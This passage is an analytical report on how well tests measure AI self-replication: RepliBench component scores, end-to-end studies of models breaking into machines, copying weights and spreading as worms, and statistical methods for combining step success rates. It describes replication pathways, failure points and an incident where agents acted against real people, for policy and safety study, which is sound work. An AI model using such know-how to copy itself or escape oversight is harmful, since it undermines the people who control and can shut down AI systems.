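Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. In an invented example, a domain with 20 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a score of 46% would be statistically indistinguishable from one of 50%. If most of the variation came from differences between tasks, running each task more often would help little, and the testers would need more tasks.

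The scores may also be too low. AISI often lacked access to fine-tuning tools, gave models less computing power during the test than they could have used, and did not always build a harness for the tests. In its separate tests of cyber skills, two weeks of work on one model's harness and prompts raised the success rate by almost 10 percentage points. A similar gain on replication tasks would have raised the weakest domain above 50%.

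No newer scores are public. The posts AISI had published by 26 October 2026 include neither further replication results nor a second edition of the trends report. The institute may well have continued testing, since *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that until December 2025 it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. But anyone else who wants to set a threshold has to rely on figures more than a year old. These predate Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which AISI has examined for other kinds of behaviour. Given how fast the scores rose up to 2025, the best current models would almost certainly score well above 60%.

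### What separate tests leave out

Component tasks start from a prepared state, so they don't test whether an agent can use what it produced in the previous step. In experiments by Kinniment and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck trying to work out how to access the wallet's credentials. It would have passed a test that ended once the wallet existed. A separate test of paying for a server might have started with a funded wallet and its credentials in a known place. The agent could in principle pass both tests and still be unable to pay for anything with the wallet it had made.

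An early mistake can also affect later steps. In an exercise that required it to deceive a consenting student, the same agent first researched a different person with the student's name and used that research in what it wrote next. If the testers had split the exercise into separate tasks, they would presumably have supplied the right information at the start of the writing task, and the earlier mistake would have caused only one failure.

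The artificial set-up of a test sometimes protects an agent from its own mistakes. Kinniment and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude to make sure that its own program would restart after a crash. To check its work, the agent tried to shut the program down. The agent kept running only because the real program was somewhere else. It failed the task anyway, but the example shows how an error in one step can prevent an agent from reaching the next, which separate scores for each step would not reveal.

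These models are old, and the newest ones are much better at long tasks. In December 2025, AISI found that models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required success at several stages. By spring 2026, according to AISI, two models had completed one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The simulation did not test replication, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model that can do the individual steps will still fail to connect them.

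Real defences are harder to imitate. AISI notes that a system replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. A simulated cloud provider that exists for one task is unlikely to freeze an account a week later because the payments look odd. When steps are tested separately, each task also begins with a clean record, whereas a real provider could connect several small signs that something was wrong. Scores on persistence are particularly hard to interpret, because building software to control a network of machines is quite different from keeping control of those machines while people try to take them back.

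Some steps are illegal to test for real, and others are too dangerous, expensive or slow. Researchers cannot present forged documents to a bank to see whether it accepts them, and testing whether an agent can survive for six months would take six months. To get around this problem, Kinniment and colleagues intercepted emails and played the part of the recipient. Giving agents access to the real internet is also risky. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times with open internet access. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

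Uuk and colleagues argue that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run tests that closely match real conditions. If they are right, a trigger that requires realistic proof of the full capability might not fire until a model has replicated outside a test. To act sooner, regulators would have to accept some simulated evidence.

Component tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. They usually require a particular method, while an agent with a broader goal can look for another. A model that fails the identity check in RepliBench might choose a provider that does not ask for identification in a full run. The test would correctly record that the model could not forge the documents, but it would not show whether the model could obtain a server.

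The case for using RepliBench as evidence of safety is that its tasks are simpler than their real counterparts. If a model cannot open an account on a simulated website, it probably cannot do so on a real one that is trying to keep it out. But passing the tests does not prove that a model can replicate, as AISI acknowledges even for a perfect score, so a regulator cannot use high scores as proof. The tests therefore become less useful as models improve, because once a model passes nearly all of them, its developer can no longer cite the results as evidence that it cannot replicate.

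Component tests would be more useful if researchers could show that the scores predict what happens in longer tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this for a wider set of risks in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They scored 13 models on 29 short evaluations of motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and combined the results into one number per model. They then ran the models through 400 longer simulated cases, counting it as a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios instead of averages.

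This is encouraging, but some agreement was to be expected because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around the traits they had scored. Their result also concerns loss of control as a whole, of which replication is at most a small part. To find out whether RepliBench scores predict replication, researchers would have to test the same group of models on both the separate tasks and the whole sequence.

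## What do tests of the whole sequence show?

By 2026, several AI systems could start on one machine and, in a single run, set up a working copy of a model on another. The best system succeeded in about four out of five runs. But the tests start and end at very different points, and none of the main ones has required a system to earn money, find a machine on the open internet and keep its copy running while people try to remove it. If a law required only "success in an end-to-end test", a system that copied itself to a machine it could already use might meet that requirement.

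### Where the tests start and stop

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the shortest version of the sequence on two systems, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each system already had access to the place where the copy would go and had to get a separate, live copy of itself running there. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten.

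In March 2025 the Fudan group extended the work to 32 systems. After several hundred trials, it reported that 11 of the systems could replicate, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. This is a count of systems, not attempts, so it does not show how reliably any of them replicated. Air and colleagues cite one pass rate from the study, 70% for a system built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

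In a May 2026 study for Palisade Research, Air and colleagues started the test at an earlier step. Their agents began without access to the target machine and had to break into it before they could copy anything. But the researchers told the agents where the target was and had equipped it with the chips and disk space the copy would need. A run counted as a success once the copy answered a request.

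In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. They built it around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip, released it on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it spread for seven days. They repeated this 15 times and counted how many machines the worm reached, rather than recording only a pass or fail.

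In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) focused on cheap household devices such as television boxes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, with a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get an AI model working on each. The agents did not have to break in, because the target machines required no login. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), accordingly calls these simplified tests with some security steps removed.

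| Test | Start | Break-in needed? | Finish | What the system installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | access to the target | no | a separate copy is running | its own model |
| Air and colleagues | one machine, with the target's address | yes | the copy answers a request | its own model, or Qwen's in the case of Claude and GPT |
| Guan and colleagues | one machine on a network of 33 | yes | seven days have passed | its agent program, plus its model where the hardware allowed |
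| Zhou and Freeman | one machine on a network of eight | no | a model works on every machine | a separate, smaller model |

Where a test starts can change how models compare. In Air and colleagues' test, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both produced a working copy in 33% of runs. But the Qwen model took full control of the target in 28 of 48 runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 34 of 36. Among the runs that gained full control, which is roughly where the Fudan trials began, the Qwen model succeeded in 57% and GPT-5.4 in 35%. A rule with a 50% threshold would therefore cover neither model if the test started before the break-in, and only the Qwen model if it started afterwards.

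### Where runs broke down

Air and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series against the same target. The rates below are shares of the runs in which the model did not refuse the task.

| Milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the target application | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
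| Obtained login details | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Logged in to the machine | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| Took full control of it | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| Found the model files | 97% | 100% | 97% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Put the weights on the target | 22% | 86% | 97% | 43% | 26% | 81% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% | 0% | 1% | 33% |
| Copy answered a request | 6% | 16% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
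| Full successes | 2 of 36 | 6 of 37 | 29 of 36 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 85 | 12 of 36 |

Every model took full control of the target in more than 90% of runs. Opus 4 did so in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. If a policy treated control of another machine as a sign of replication, all six models would easily meet that standard, including two that never completed a copy.

As the Claude models improved, their runs failed at later steps. Opus 4 found the weights in 35 runs but transferred them in only eight of those. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 runs and started the copy in 26, but only six of those copies answered. Opus 4.6 failed seven runs, five of them at that last step.

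OpenAI's models got stuck one step earlier, at starting the copy. GPT-5 put the weights on the target 20 times but never got the copy to start. GPT-5.4 started it in 12 of 29 cases, and all 12 copies answered.

The results agree with AISI's separate 2025 tests, in which leading models struggled to replicate onto computing resources. The late steps are mostly systems administration. For the largest Qwen model, an agent has to move about 119 gigabytes, match the software to the machine's chips and get the model to load. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, similarly says of Anthropic's experiment that anyone who has tried to run an open model on an unfamiliar computer knows how many things can go wrong.

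The open-weight models, which copied themselves, did worse than Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in nine of 47 runs, or 19%. Among the smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in four of 31, and the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in none of 25.

With these models, Air and colleagues divided the work between two agents so that neither would run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The first agent broke in and then had to launch the second to do the copying. The largest Qwen model took full control of the target in 30 runs but launched the copying agent in only 15. Qwen3.6-27B launched it in 27 of 28 runs and put the weights on the target in all 27, but started the copied model in only 16.

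Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to overfull context or timed-out transfers, not to limits on what the models can do. This is only partly convincing. A time limit may be a feature of the test rather than the model, and a longer one might have turned some failures into successes. But the amount of context a model can handle is a limit of the model itself, at least until someone builds a harness that works around it.

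### How much depends on the harness

Guan and colleagues built a harness for exactly this kind of work. Their worm gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines and replicated to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (Their paper also gives a figure of 73.8% for the share of the network exploited, but this is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities identified. As a share of the 33 machines it is 70%.)

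The worm therefore replicated to about 88% of the machines it had broken into. Opus 4.5 produced a working copy on only 16% of the machines it had taken over, although it was surely the more capable model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the study in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*) and noted that the worm had some ready-made helper tools for the replication steps. The models in Air and colleagues' test used general-purpose harnesses and had to work out those steps themselves.

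The two figures also measure somewhat different things. Guan and colleagues' worm installed its language model only on machines with a suitable graphics chip. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent its queries to a model running on another machine. This is easier, but if the machine running the model goes down, the programs that depend on it presumably have to find another or stop. The 20.4 machines therefore include some without a complete copy of the AI system, and fewer would count under a law that requires a copy to include the weights.

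Even so, the comparison suggests that models fail at the late steps partly because of their tooling. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked specialised knowledge, and that a harness can supply much of it when it is needed. If they are right, a developer that tests only with a general-purpose harness will underestimate what its model can do. But if a regulator counted success with a purpose-built worm as the model's own ability, the developer could fairly object that people had done some of the work in advance.

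Anthropic's experiment gives the clearest example of models that could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the simplified sequence.

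However, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion mark, completed an end-to-end test in a third of its runs for Air and colleagues. Several differences between the tests might explain this. Air and colleagues gave the model a single, named target with a powerful data-centre chip, and split the task between two agents. Anthropic's worm had to cope with a network of machines that imitated much weaker devices. A claim such as "models of this size can't yet replicate end to end" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

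GLM-5.2 got a model working on all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. The pass rate is 80% if success means reaching every machine, 100% if it means setting up at least one copy, and about 98% (39 of 40) if each machine is counted separately. The 100% figure would presumably apply under a statute that defines replication as setting up "a working copy", but five trials are too few to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that usually does.

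### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a working copy, then ran that copy against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs from the original machine, 9% (10 of 114) from the first copy, and 6% (6 of 94) from the next.

Each stage used a different target, so the fall does not show that the copies were worse than the original. The copies broke in more often, with 94% and 96% of their runs reaching full control, compared with 64% of the original's. Most of their runs failed at the handover or the installation. These are still results from prepared states, because every run at the later stages started from a copy that had already worked. The 6% is therefore a conditional rate for making the next copy, and the chance that one uninterrupted run would get that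 far is lower.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software also started the agent at each new stage. When the copying agent had to launch its successor itself, the large Qwen model succeeded in two of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in one of 16. Air and colleagues then tried the whole chain outside their usual test environment, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, that copy spread to the third, and the next copy spread to the fourth, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. One success shows that such a chain is possible but does not give a pass rate.

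Guan and colleagues' worm averaged 5.1 generations of copies in a week and reached as many as seven. Zhou and Freeman found that later generations could do better than earlier ones. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. A test that stops after one copy would miss this improvement. A model just under a 50% threshold on its first attempt could therefore be well above it a few generations later.

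### Whether the system copied itself

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is the highest rate in Air and colleagues' study, but the model it copied was not itself. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install. They wanted to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they become as capable as the leading closed ones. Similarly, GLM-5.2 spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters in Anthropic's test.

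These runs don't meet a strict definition of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues acknowledge that to copy itself, Opus 4.6 would also have to exfiltrate its weights and find machines large enough to run them. The 81% figure measures how often it could break into an easy target and install a large model there, which is a precursor to self-replication for a system like Opus 4.6.

The success of later copies also depends on which model is installed. If Opus 4.6 installs a Qwen model on a new machine and does nothing more, Qwen has to make the next copy. The first step would then succeed at about the 81% rate Opus 4.6 achieved in these tests, and later steps at a rate closer to Qwen's 9% or 6%.

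A legislature might still want to cover this case, since someone who has to shut down a spreading population of AI agents will not much care whether they run on the same model as the agent that started it. The legislature would then have to define the trigger as installing any AI model that can continue the process, rather than as a system copying itself. If the rule covers only self-copying, the relevant results are those for the systems that installed their own models. Air and colleagues found a best rate of 33% among these systems.

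### The dispute over realism

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, said on X that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that they left the target machines open to anyone.

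The complaint about instructions is a weak objection to a test of capability, though it would be a good one if Anthropic had claimed that models spread on their own.

His point about who launched the programs is better. If the test software starts each agent, the run does not show that a copy can start by itself. The same criticism applies to most of Air and colleagues' chained runs, although they partly answered it with the runs in which agents launched their own successors.

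The missing login matters most. Zhou and Freeman describe the evaluations as simplified. According to 华尔街见闻, security benchmarks had already shown that models can find targets and break into them, so the open question was whether a model could set itself up on an unfamiliar device. That is a sensible reason to study installation, but a weaker reason to call the result end-to-end, because Zhou and Freeman's own small models could do the separate steps and then failed to join them. Other tests showing that models can break in therefore don't establish that GLM-5.2 would join a break-in to an installation.

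Air and colleagues did include a break-in, but they made the targets deliberately weak. Each target had one low-difficulty vulnerability and none of a company's usual layers of defense. Each also stored login details for the underlying machine in a place where real web applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues argue that these types of vulnerability are common in real software, that the agents had to find them unaided, and that models' hacking skills are advancing anyway. They add that their main contribution is the copying that follows the break-in.

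This last reply is a good defence of the later milestones, since putting a model on a machine is about as hard whether the machine was easy or difficult to break into. But it doesn't justify using the overall percentages as estimates of what would happen outside the laboratory. If better defences cut Opus 4.6's break-in rate to 20% and left the later steps unchanged, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 17%.

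Guan and colleagues used a more varied network, with Linux servers, Windows machines, small connected devices, and kinds of vulnerabilities that are common in real companies. Their worm also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended, so it was not just repeating attacks it had memorised. But the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities, so the 62% is not a forecast for an ordinary office network, where many machines may have no weakness that the worm could use. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which made it weaker in that respect than one a criminal would build.

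#### Money, targets and survival

None of the four tests required a system to earn or spend money. A worm does not need money, but the tests do not cover a system that replicates lawfully, by doing paid work and renting servers. The evidence for that route still comes from separate tasks with simulated providers. If a law required success at a whole run and accepted only these tests as proof, it would in practice apply only to replication by hijacking.

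Air and colleagues also left out the search for a target by giving the agent the target's address. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. Only a small share of servers connected to the internet have such chips. The worms in the other two hacking-style tests had to search for targets, but only among 33 machines in one test and eight in the other.

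Zhou and Freeman's work on household devices is partly a response to the shortage of suitable hardware. They ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters by splitting it across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers placed the pieces themselves, and the model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, an installation that required 100,000 tokens of output would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to be slow, with its population doubling over days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That would remove one obstacle, but the forecast is for the simplified sequence, which has no login to get past.

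Survival has the least evidence. Air and colleagues ended each standard run when the copy answered. They argue that defenders would struggle to keep up, because each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions of all kinds, and one that occupies expensive chips and transfers more than 100 gigabytes is probably easier to notice than most. Air and colleagues list large transfers and unusual chip use among the signs defenders could look for, though they point out that both are routine on machines used for AI.

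The seven-day runs come closest to testing survival and to meeting the model clause that requires a copy to keep running for a week. But the headline figures are for machines reached during the week, not copies still working at the end. A copy that the worm installed on the sixth day could not have lasted a week before the run ended. To test such a clause properly, researchers would have to keep the network running for longer and record how long each copy stayed up.

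Some outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too early to panic about Air and colleagues' results. But one of them, Casanova-Mazet, said that the speed of improvement was new. The rate of full success rose from 6% for Opus 4 (May 2025) to 16% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Weak targets cannot explain this improvement, because the older and newer models faced the same target and nearly always got into it.

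## How do success rates on steps combine into a chance of full replication?

Researchers have tested the whole sequence only in the versions they have managed to build. For a longer version, in which a system also earns money and keeps its copy running for a month, a regulator would have to estimate the chance of success from results on the individual steps. The regulator can multiply the success rates if each one comes from runs that had already completed the earlier steps. Rates from separate tests, such as those in RepliBench, do not meet this condition, so they are consistent with a wide range of chances of full replication.

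### The chain rule

Suppose replication requires n steps in a fixed order, and let $S_i$ stand for success at step i. Then

$$P(\text{all}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_n\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so every factor after the first is a conditional step rate. The runs that Air and colleagues did with their largest Qwen model show why the rule works. Of 47 runs, 30 took full control of the target, 12 of those 30 went on to find the model files, and nine of those 12 produced a working copy:

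$$\frac{30}{47}\times\frac{12}{30}\times\frac{9}{12}=\frac{9}{47}\approx 19\%.$$

The intermediate counts cancel, whatever caused the failures. The steps do not have to be independent of one another.

If every conditional rate is the same number p, the chance of completing all n steps is p to the power n, which falls quickly as steps are added:

| Rate at each step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps |
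|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

A model with a 90% success rate at each of ten steps completes all ten only about a third of the time. To complete eight equally hard steps in half of its runs, it needs a success rate of about 92% at each. Over eight steps, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 95% roughly quadruples the chance of full success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that small improvements in an agent's error rate can therefore look like the sudden emergence of a new ability.

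Real steps are not equally hard, and one hard step can lower the overall success rate more than all the others combined. Of the 26 copies that Claude Opus 4.5 started in 37 runs, only six (23%) answered. Doing every earlier step perfectly would have raised its overall rate only from 16% to 23%, while getting 90% of the started copies to answer would have raised it to 63%.

The number of steps means little without their success rates, because it depends on how finely someone divides the task. One step with an 81% success rate can also be described as two steps with 90% rates, and the chance of completing both is still 81%.

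### Checking the worm's 37%

Clark applied the chain rule to the AI worm built by Guan and colleagues. The worm identified a machine's weakness about 80% of the time, broke in about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time:

$$0.80\times 0.53\times 0.88\approx 0.37.$$

Multiplying the rates is correct here because the second and third are conditional. Guan and colleagues define the break-in rate as the success rate when the worm had correctly identified the weakness. Their 88% covers only machines that the worm had already broken into.

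However, the rates are calculated in different ways. Guan and colleagues calculated the first two for each machine and then averaged across machines, because the worm made many more attempts on the difficult ones. It broke into one machine in all 15 attempts and into another in only four of 64. The 88% is instead a share of attempts. Across all 954 attempts, the worm identified the weakness in 785, broke in during 346 and copied itself in 306, an overall replication rate of 32%.

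Even with consistent averaging, the product of the average success rates for each step can differ slightly from the average chance of completing them all. For weaknesses of a general type, such as a badly configured service, the worm's average identification rate was 82.6% and its average break-in rate was 54.5%. These multiply to 45.0%, but the average rate for completing both steps was 47.6%. It was higher because machines whose weakness was easy to identify also tended to be easy to break into.

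The denominators need checking too. Guan and colleagues describe the worm's break-in rate as 44% "over all attempts", but 346 is 44% of the 785 attempts that got past identification and only 36% of all 954. Taking that phrase literally and multiplying 44% by 88% gives 39%, which is too high. All these figures are for one attempt on one machine, and the worm reached 62% of the network because it had a week to keep trying.

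### Why separate rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying pass rates from component tasks assumes that the steps are independent and that each is as hard in a full run as it is from a prepared state. If either assumption is wrong, the result can be too low or too high.

The product of the steps' success rates is too low if successes tend to occur together. For example, a model might pass each of three tasks half the time because it can handle only half of the possible server set-ups. If the same set-ups suit it at every step, it completes the whole sequence half the time, while multiplication gives 12.5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which one hidden condition decides the outcome of every attempt, so passing two steps is exactly as likely as passing one. The product is too high if success at one step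 makes success at another less likely, for example if the cheap servers that a model is good at renting are too small to run a copy.

It may also be too high because an agent's earlier steps can leave a machine in a state that makes later steps harder. Guan and colleagues tested the copying step alone on five machines, giving the worm full access at the start. It installed its agent program in 30 of 32 attempts, or 94%, compared with 88% in the full runs. The difference is in the expected direction, but the machines were different, and 32 attempts are too few to rule out chance.

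The same experiment shows that the calculation can easily omit a step. Only 22 of the 32 attempts, or 69%, also got a language model running on the new machine. The 88% does not cover that step because Guan and colleagues ran the model on a shared pool of servers in the seven-day runs to save on hardware. Replacing 88% with 69% in Clark's calculation gives about 29%, but that figure combines a rate from prepared states with two from full runs.

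Limits on computing power can also make a full run harder to complete than its separate steps. AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. It estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. When steps are tested separately, an agent usually gets a fresh budget for each one, so it could pass every test and still run out before finishing the full sequence.

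However, an agent in a full run may find a way around a step. When Air and colleagues set copies of the large Qwen model against a second target, 79% of runs completed the login milestone, but 94% took full control, which was supposed to come after login. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a conditional rate of 119%, which is impossible. Login was not necessary on that machine because there was a more direct route to full control.

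Some agents in the same study also downloaded the public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the original machine, although nobody had suggested it. These agents would have failed a component task that required a transfer between the two machines.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

A regulator who knows only the separate rates can still put limits on the chance of full success. Suppose that every step is necessary and would have the same overall success rate in a full run as in its own test. Then, however the successes are related,

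$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

The upper limit holds because a run must complete the hardest step to complete the whole sequence. The lower limit comes from adding up the steps' failure rates, since the chance that at least one step fails cannot be greater than their sum.

The worm's three failure rates are 20%, 47% and 12%, which add up to 79%. If these rates had come from separate tests, the chance of full success could be anywhere from 21% to 53%. The product of the three success rates, 37%, is inside this range, but someone who knew only the separate rates would have no reason to prefer it to 25% or 50%.

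With more steps, the range can become too wide to be useful. A model with a 90% pass rate on each of ten tasks could complete the whole sequence in anywhere between 0% and 90% of runs. In the worst case, every run fails at exactly one step, and the failures are spread evenly across the ten steps. A law that required 90% on every task could apply to a model that had never replicated and never would without further improvement.

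Dependence between steps matters much less at higher success rates. To guarantee full success in at least half of runs, a model needs a success rate of about 94% at each of eight steps, or 95% at each of ten. If the steps were independent, it would need about 92% or 93%. So meeting a requirement of 95% on each of ten tasks would be strong evidence that a model can fully replicate, if the tasks were realistic and covered every important step.

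Published scores are far below that level. AISI's top scores by domain in late 2025 were 84%, 80%, 70% and 46%, which multiply to about 22%. If these are treated as success rates for four necessary steps, the chance of full replication could be anywhere from 0% to 46%. This range is only a rough guide, since the scores are averages and may combine results from different models.

The limits also do not hold if the steps differ between the separate tests and the full run. The true chance of success can be below the lower limit if prepared states make the steps easier, or above the upper limit if an agent can go around its weakest step.

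### Estimating a very small chance

A model may be so unlikely to replicate that testers would need thousands of full runs to see one success. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small chances from partial runs.

The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in order. Testers run the agent several times on each subtask, starting from a human-written solution to everything before it, and then multiply the success rates. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which first treats every possible success rate on each subtask as equally likely and then updates on the results.

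Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that one of the tasks had four milestones, and that two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in a single trial.

By contrast, 40 failed runs of the whole task would rule out only success rates above about 9%, with similar confidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result from reliability engineering that gives about the same limit for 40 failures spread over the four milestones, if success at one milestone may depend in any way on success at another. The drop from 9% to one in 2,700 therefore comes from assuming that the rates can be multiplied. If a developer cited such a figure as evidence that its model was below a trigger, a regulator should first ask for evidence supporting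 that assumption.

The other method, "expert best-of-N", allows a human to help. At each point in the task, the model produces N possible continuations, which the testers sort by how likely the model was to write them. An expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses number i on the list, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}.$$

The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The decrease is meant to reflect that a choice further down the list required more help from the expert. But if the first continuation is good enough at all ten points in a task, the model might well have succeeded without help, and the estimate is still (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

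### How well the estimates matched reality

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks that were easy enough for those rates to be measured directly. The tasks came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and involved running programs and solving logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for the easier ones, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone.

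They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone, in order, as well as at the end. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

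Milestone estimates can be too low because agents sometimes reached the right answer without passing the milestones in the prescribed order. If 40% of runs succeed by the expected route and another 20% by a different one, the true success rate is 60%, but a milestone estimate that is exact for the expected route will still be 40%. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in complex real tasks, which usually allow more routes. Replication is probably one of these tasks, since there are alternative ways to get servers and weights.

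The good result under strict grading offers limited reassurance. Phuong and colleagues started each subtask from a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues started it from a state that the model had itself reached in an earlier successful attempt. The rates that Højmark and colleagues measured were therefore true conditional rates, and by the chain rule their product must equal the chance of full success, apart from sampling error. Their experiment does not test what happens when testers supply a cleaner starting point than the agent would have left for itself, which could push the estimate up.

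Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were consistently too low and bore little relation to the actual success rates. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the factor of at most one half, which the method applies even where almost any continuation would work. They call the method unreliable for safety decisions, which seems right, because a company that relied on it could conclude that a model was far below a trigger that the model had already met.

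Højmark and colleagues proved that, if the milestones are necessary, the milestone method's estimates vary less than those from the same number of complete runs. They also suggest borrowing other techniques from statistics and physics for estimating rare events. A related approach is to run the whole task a modest number of times and extrapolate to a very large number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) reports that the standard ways of doing this have statistical flaws that make the predictions less accurate, particularly when data are scarce, as they will be for any model that rarely achieves full replication.

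### What a failure erases

A single trial also differs from a campaign, in which an agent keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the same record of failures can support very different conclusions about a campaign, depending on how much progress the agent loses with each failure.

Suppose there are k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p, and it has B attempts in total, where trying one milestone once counts as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly

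$$B\,p^k.$$

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

With four milestones, a one-in-a-thousand success rate at each, and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a one in ten billion chance of full replication, and the second gives about four in a million.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They found, at a confidence level of 97.5%, that an agent that loses all progress with each failure could make 185 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. An agent that keeps its progress could make only ten.

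Replication is presumably somewhere in between. If an installation fails, the agent still has the server it rented and can try again, but it has to start over if the provider notices something odd and closes the account. A developer that presents a record of failures as evidence of safety should therefore explain which kinds of progress an agent would keep after a failure.

The amount of testing needed also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. For a limit of one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, about 1,200 test attempts with no successes would be enough if each failure erased all progress. If the agent kept its progress, about 16 million would be needed.

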